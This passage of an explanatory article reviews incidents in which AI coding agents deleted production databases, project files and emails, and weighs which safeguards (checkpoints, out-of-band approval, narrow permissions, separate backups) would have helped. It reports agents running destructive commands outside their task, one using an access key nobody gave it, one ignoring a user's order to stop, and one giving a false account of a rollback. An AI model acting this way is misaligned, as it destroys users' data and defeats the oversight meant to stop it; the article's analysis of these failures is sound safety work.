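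In a post reproduced in deepakness's *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, Grigorev writes that Terraform deleted the database, which held 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboards, and the automatic snapshots he had counted on as backups. According to a press report quoted on the forum Lemmy, Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. In the PocketOS case, too, the provider was able to recover data that the customer could not.

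### 48,000 files in 103 seconds, September 2026

On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described a Reddit post by a developer who said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from his live project. The story depends on that post, which has since disappeared.

The developer had asked for eleven repairs to a set of programs that analyse old stock-option data. He told the agent to make copies, repair and test those, and leave the originals alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. Ten repairs went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to replace an old test copy of the project with a new one, so it first set about deleting the old copy.

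The old test copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the live files. The Czech article *AI dostala přístup k počítači* on Centrum.cz explains that the agent's own clean-up script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but did not recognise junctions. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there too. Of the 55,550 files it removed, only 7,332 belonged to the test copy.

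The developer had approved work on copies, and the agent was trying to do that. The damage came from a smaller decision about how the script should handle pointers, a detail that hardly any plan would mention. The copy contained 614 pointers into the original, so it gave little protection.

The script ran for 103 seconds and deleted an average of 468 live files per second. Someone who took ten seconds to stop it would have lost about 4,700 files. Keeping the loss below 100 files would have meant stopping it within about a fifth of a second. The whole deletion was presumably a single tool call, so pausing the agent after every few calls would not have interrupted it.

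The script also destroyed most of the project's local Git repository, including the stored file contents and their history. Git still had a list of 7,221 file paths but could no longer restore the files. *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi, points out that Claude Code's own undo feature does not cover such deletions either. Reddit users suggested file recovery software and Windows' built-in shadow copies, but it is unclear whether the developer recovered anything.

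### The television edit, October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, weeks before its premiere. The claim came from unnamed sources (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*), who told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* also includes a denial from TV4, the channel that commissioned the show.

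TV4 confirmed that the edit was gone. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. The channel's statements about AI changed during the day, according to *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, an article in the Russian news outlet The Insider. At first TV4 knew nothing about an AI explanation. Then its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an AI agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. By about 3 p.m., TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, not AI. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported the same finding on 19 October.

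Neither side has made its evidence public. Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, TV4 announced its conclusion within hours of the story, and Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. The case is best treated as a data loss with a disputed cause. The public record doesn't show what the supposed agent's task was, what anyone had approved or how long the deletion took. The accounts agree that nobody could recover the finished edit.

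### Which safeguards would have helped

The table gives a judgement for each case. Nobody can rerun these events with different safeguards, so the answers are informed guesses.

| Case | Stop between stages | Check at the commit point | Narrower permissions | Separate backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No, because the deletion was not part of the job | Yes, if a person had to confirm it and could see what the volume held | Yes | Would have shortened the disruption |
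| Replit | Only if the system enforced it | Probably | Yes | Existed, and restored the data |
| DataTalks.Club | Possibly, if a review had found the setup mistake | Yes, if Grigorev had read the list of deletions | Yes | Would have made Amazon's help unnecessary |
| 48,000 files | Unlikely | Doubtful, because the script looked careful | Yes | Would have saved everything up to the last copy |
| Television edit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, whoever deleted the edit |

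Checkpoints between stages work poorly against these deletions, which happened within a stage as side effects of tasks that sounded harmless. An earlier successful run doesn't guarantee safety either. TechRadar reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried an OpenClaw agent on a small test inbox before giving it access to her real one. The test went well, but in her real inbox the agent began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails, even though she told it to stop.

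A check at the commit point would have come at the right time, but the agent must not be able to pass it alone. Crane complained that Railway's API did not require anyone to type "DELETE". Several commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, replied that the agent would have supplied the confirmation itself. One commenter described using a preview before merging records, but an agent with the access key could request the preview and then the merge. Crane's proposal avoids this problem by asking for approval through a channel the agent cannot access, such as a text message to a person.

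The person approving a deletion would also have to understand the request. The agent's command identified the PocketOS volume only by a string of letters and digits and did not mention production, so someone who thought it was a test disk might well have approved its removal. In the case of the 48,000 files, a reviewer would have had to notice that the script protected against one kind of pointer but not another.

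Narrower permissions work even when nobody notices a mistake. If the agent's token could only change web addresses, its request to Railway would have returned an error. If the agent's account had been unable to delete anything in the live project folder, the clean-up script would have failed at the first junction. But somebody has to set these limits in advance and know how much access they are granting, which Crane did not.

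A backup helps after a deletion only if the same command cannot delete the backup too. The commands that did the damage could also delete the snapshots at DataTalks.Club, the local Git history and, by Crane's account, the volume backups at PocketOS. Customers of each provider would have been safer with a copy stored elsewhere under a different access key.

### How far the reports can be trusted

Like posts on X, news reports tend to cover dramatic losses. They seldom mention deletions that a reviewer blocked, so they cannot show how often agents cause damage or how often safeguards prevent it.

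Early case reports can also make a deletion look irreversible when it isn't. Crane, Lemkin and Grigorev all had reason to think at first that much of their data was permanently lost, but all three recovered it within days.

Many of these accounts come from only one of the parties involved. The only source for the case of the 48,000 files is the developer's deleted post. Most of the detail about DataTalks.Club comes from Grigorev, though he had little reason to invent a story in which he made the mistakes. Railway answered Crane in public and contradicted him on the tokens and the backups. The other accounts might have changed in similar ways if the other side had responded.

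An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is even weaker evidence. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published the answer as a confession. The agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. But a language model produces such an answer like any other text, by continuing the conversation. Given a record of a disaster and a user demanding reasons, it will write a plausible explanation, which may not match what led to the deletion. Commenters on Hacker News objected to the word "confession" for this reason. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", which sounds like a person's explanation, and its claim about the rollback was false.

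Such answers can still suggest what to check. Crane writes that the rules the agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and with PocketOS's own. A log of the agent's actions could show whether it had opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request.

### The dispute over blame

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, PocketOS's project rules forbade such commands, and he was paying for what he considered the best model available. Still, the agent looked for an access key that nobody had given it for the task, then used it to delete something it had not properly identified. An employee who did the same would face serious questions, even if the company had stored its keys badly. Tom's Hardware found no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

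Many commenters on Hacker News instead blamed Crane for letting an agent work where it could find a powerful token and for not checking where his backups were. One argued that a language model can in principle produce any sequence of commands, so written rules make a disaster less likely but only a technical barrier can prevent it. Reddit users similarly blamed the developer who lost 48,000 files, since he apparently had no copy on another machine. Tom's Hardware attributed Grigorev's loss to improper supervision.

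Others defended Crane, arguing that customers have to trust a vendor's claims at some point and that a person could also have deleted the volume, believing it was only for testing. Abdelwahab accepts part of the responsibility on Railway's behalf. He writes that an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, that this interpretation can drift, and that providers should therefore make destructive actions slow and easy to undo.

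Both sides identify a real cause. A more careful agent would have left the database alone, and a narrower token would have made the deletion impossible. To prevent the next loss, it is better to start with permissions and backups, because they also protect data from people. If TV4's explanation is right, a season of television was lost to a person's mistake and a failed backup, with no agent involved. But an agent whose job is to merge customer records needs permission to merge them, so whether it combines the father's record with his son's depends on its judgement or on someone who checks the pair first.
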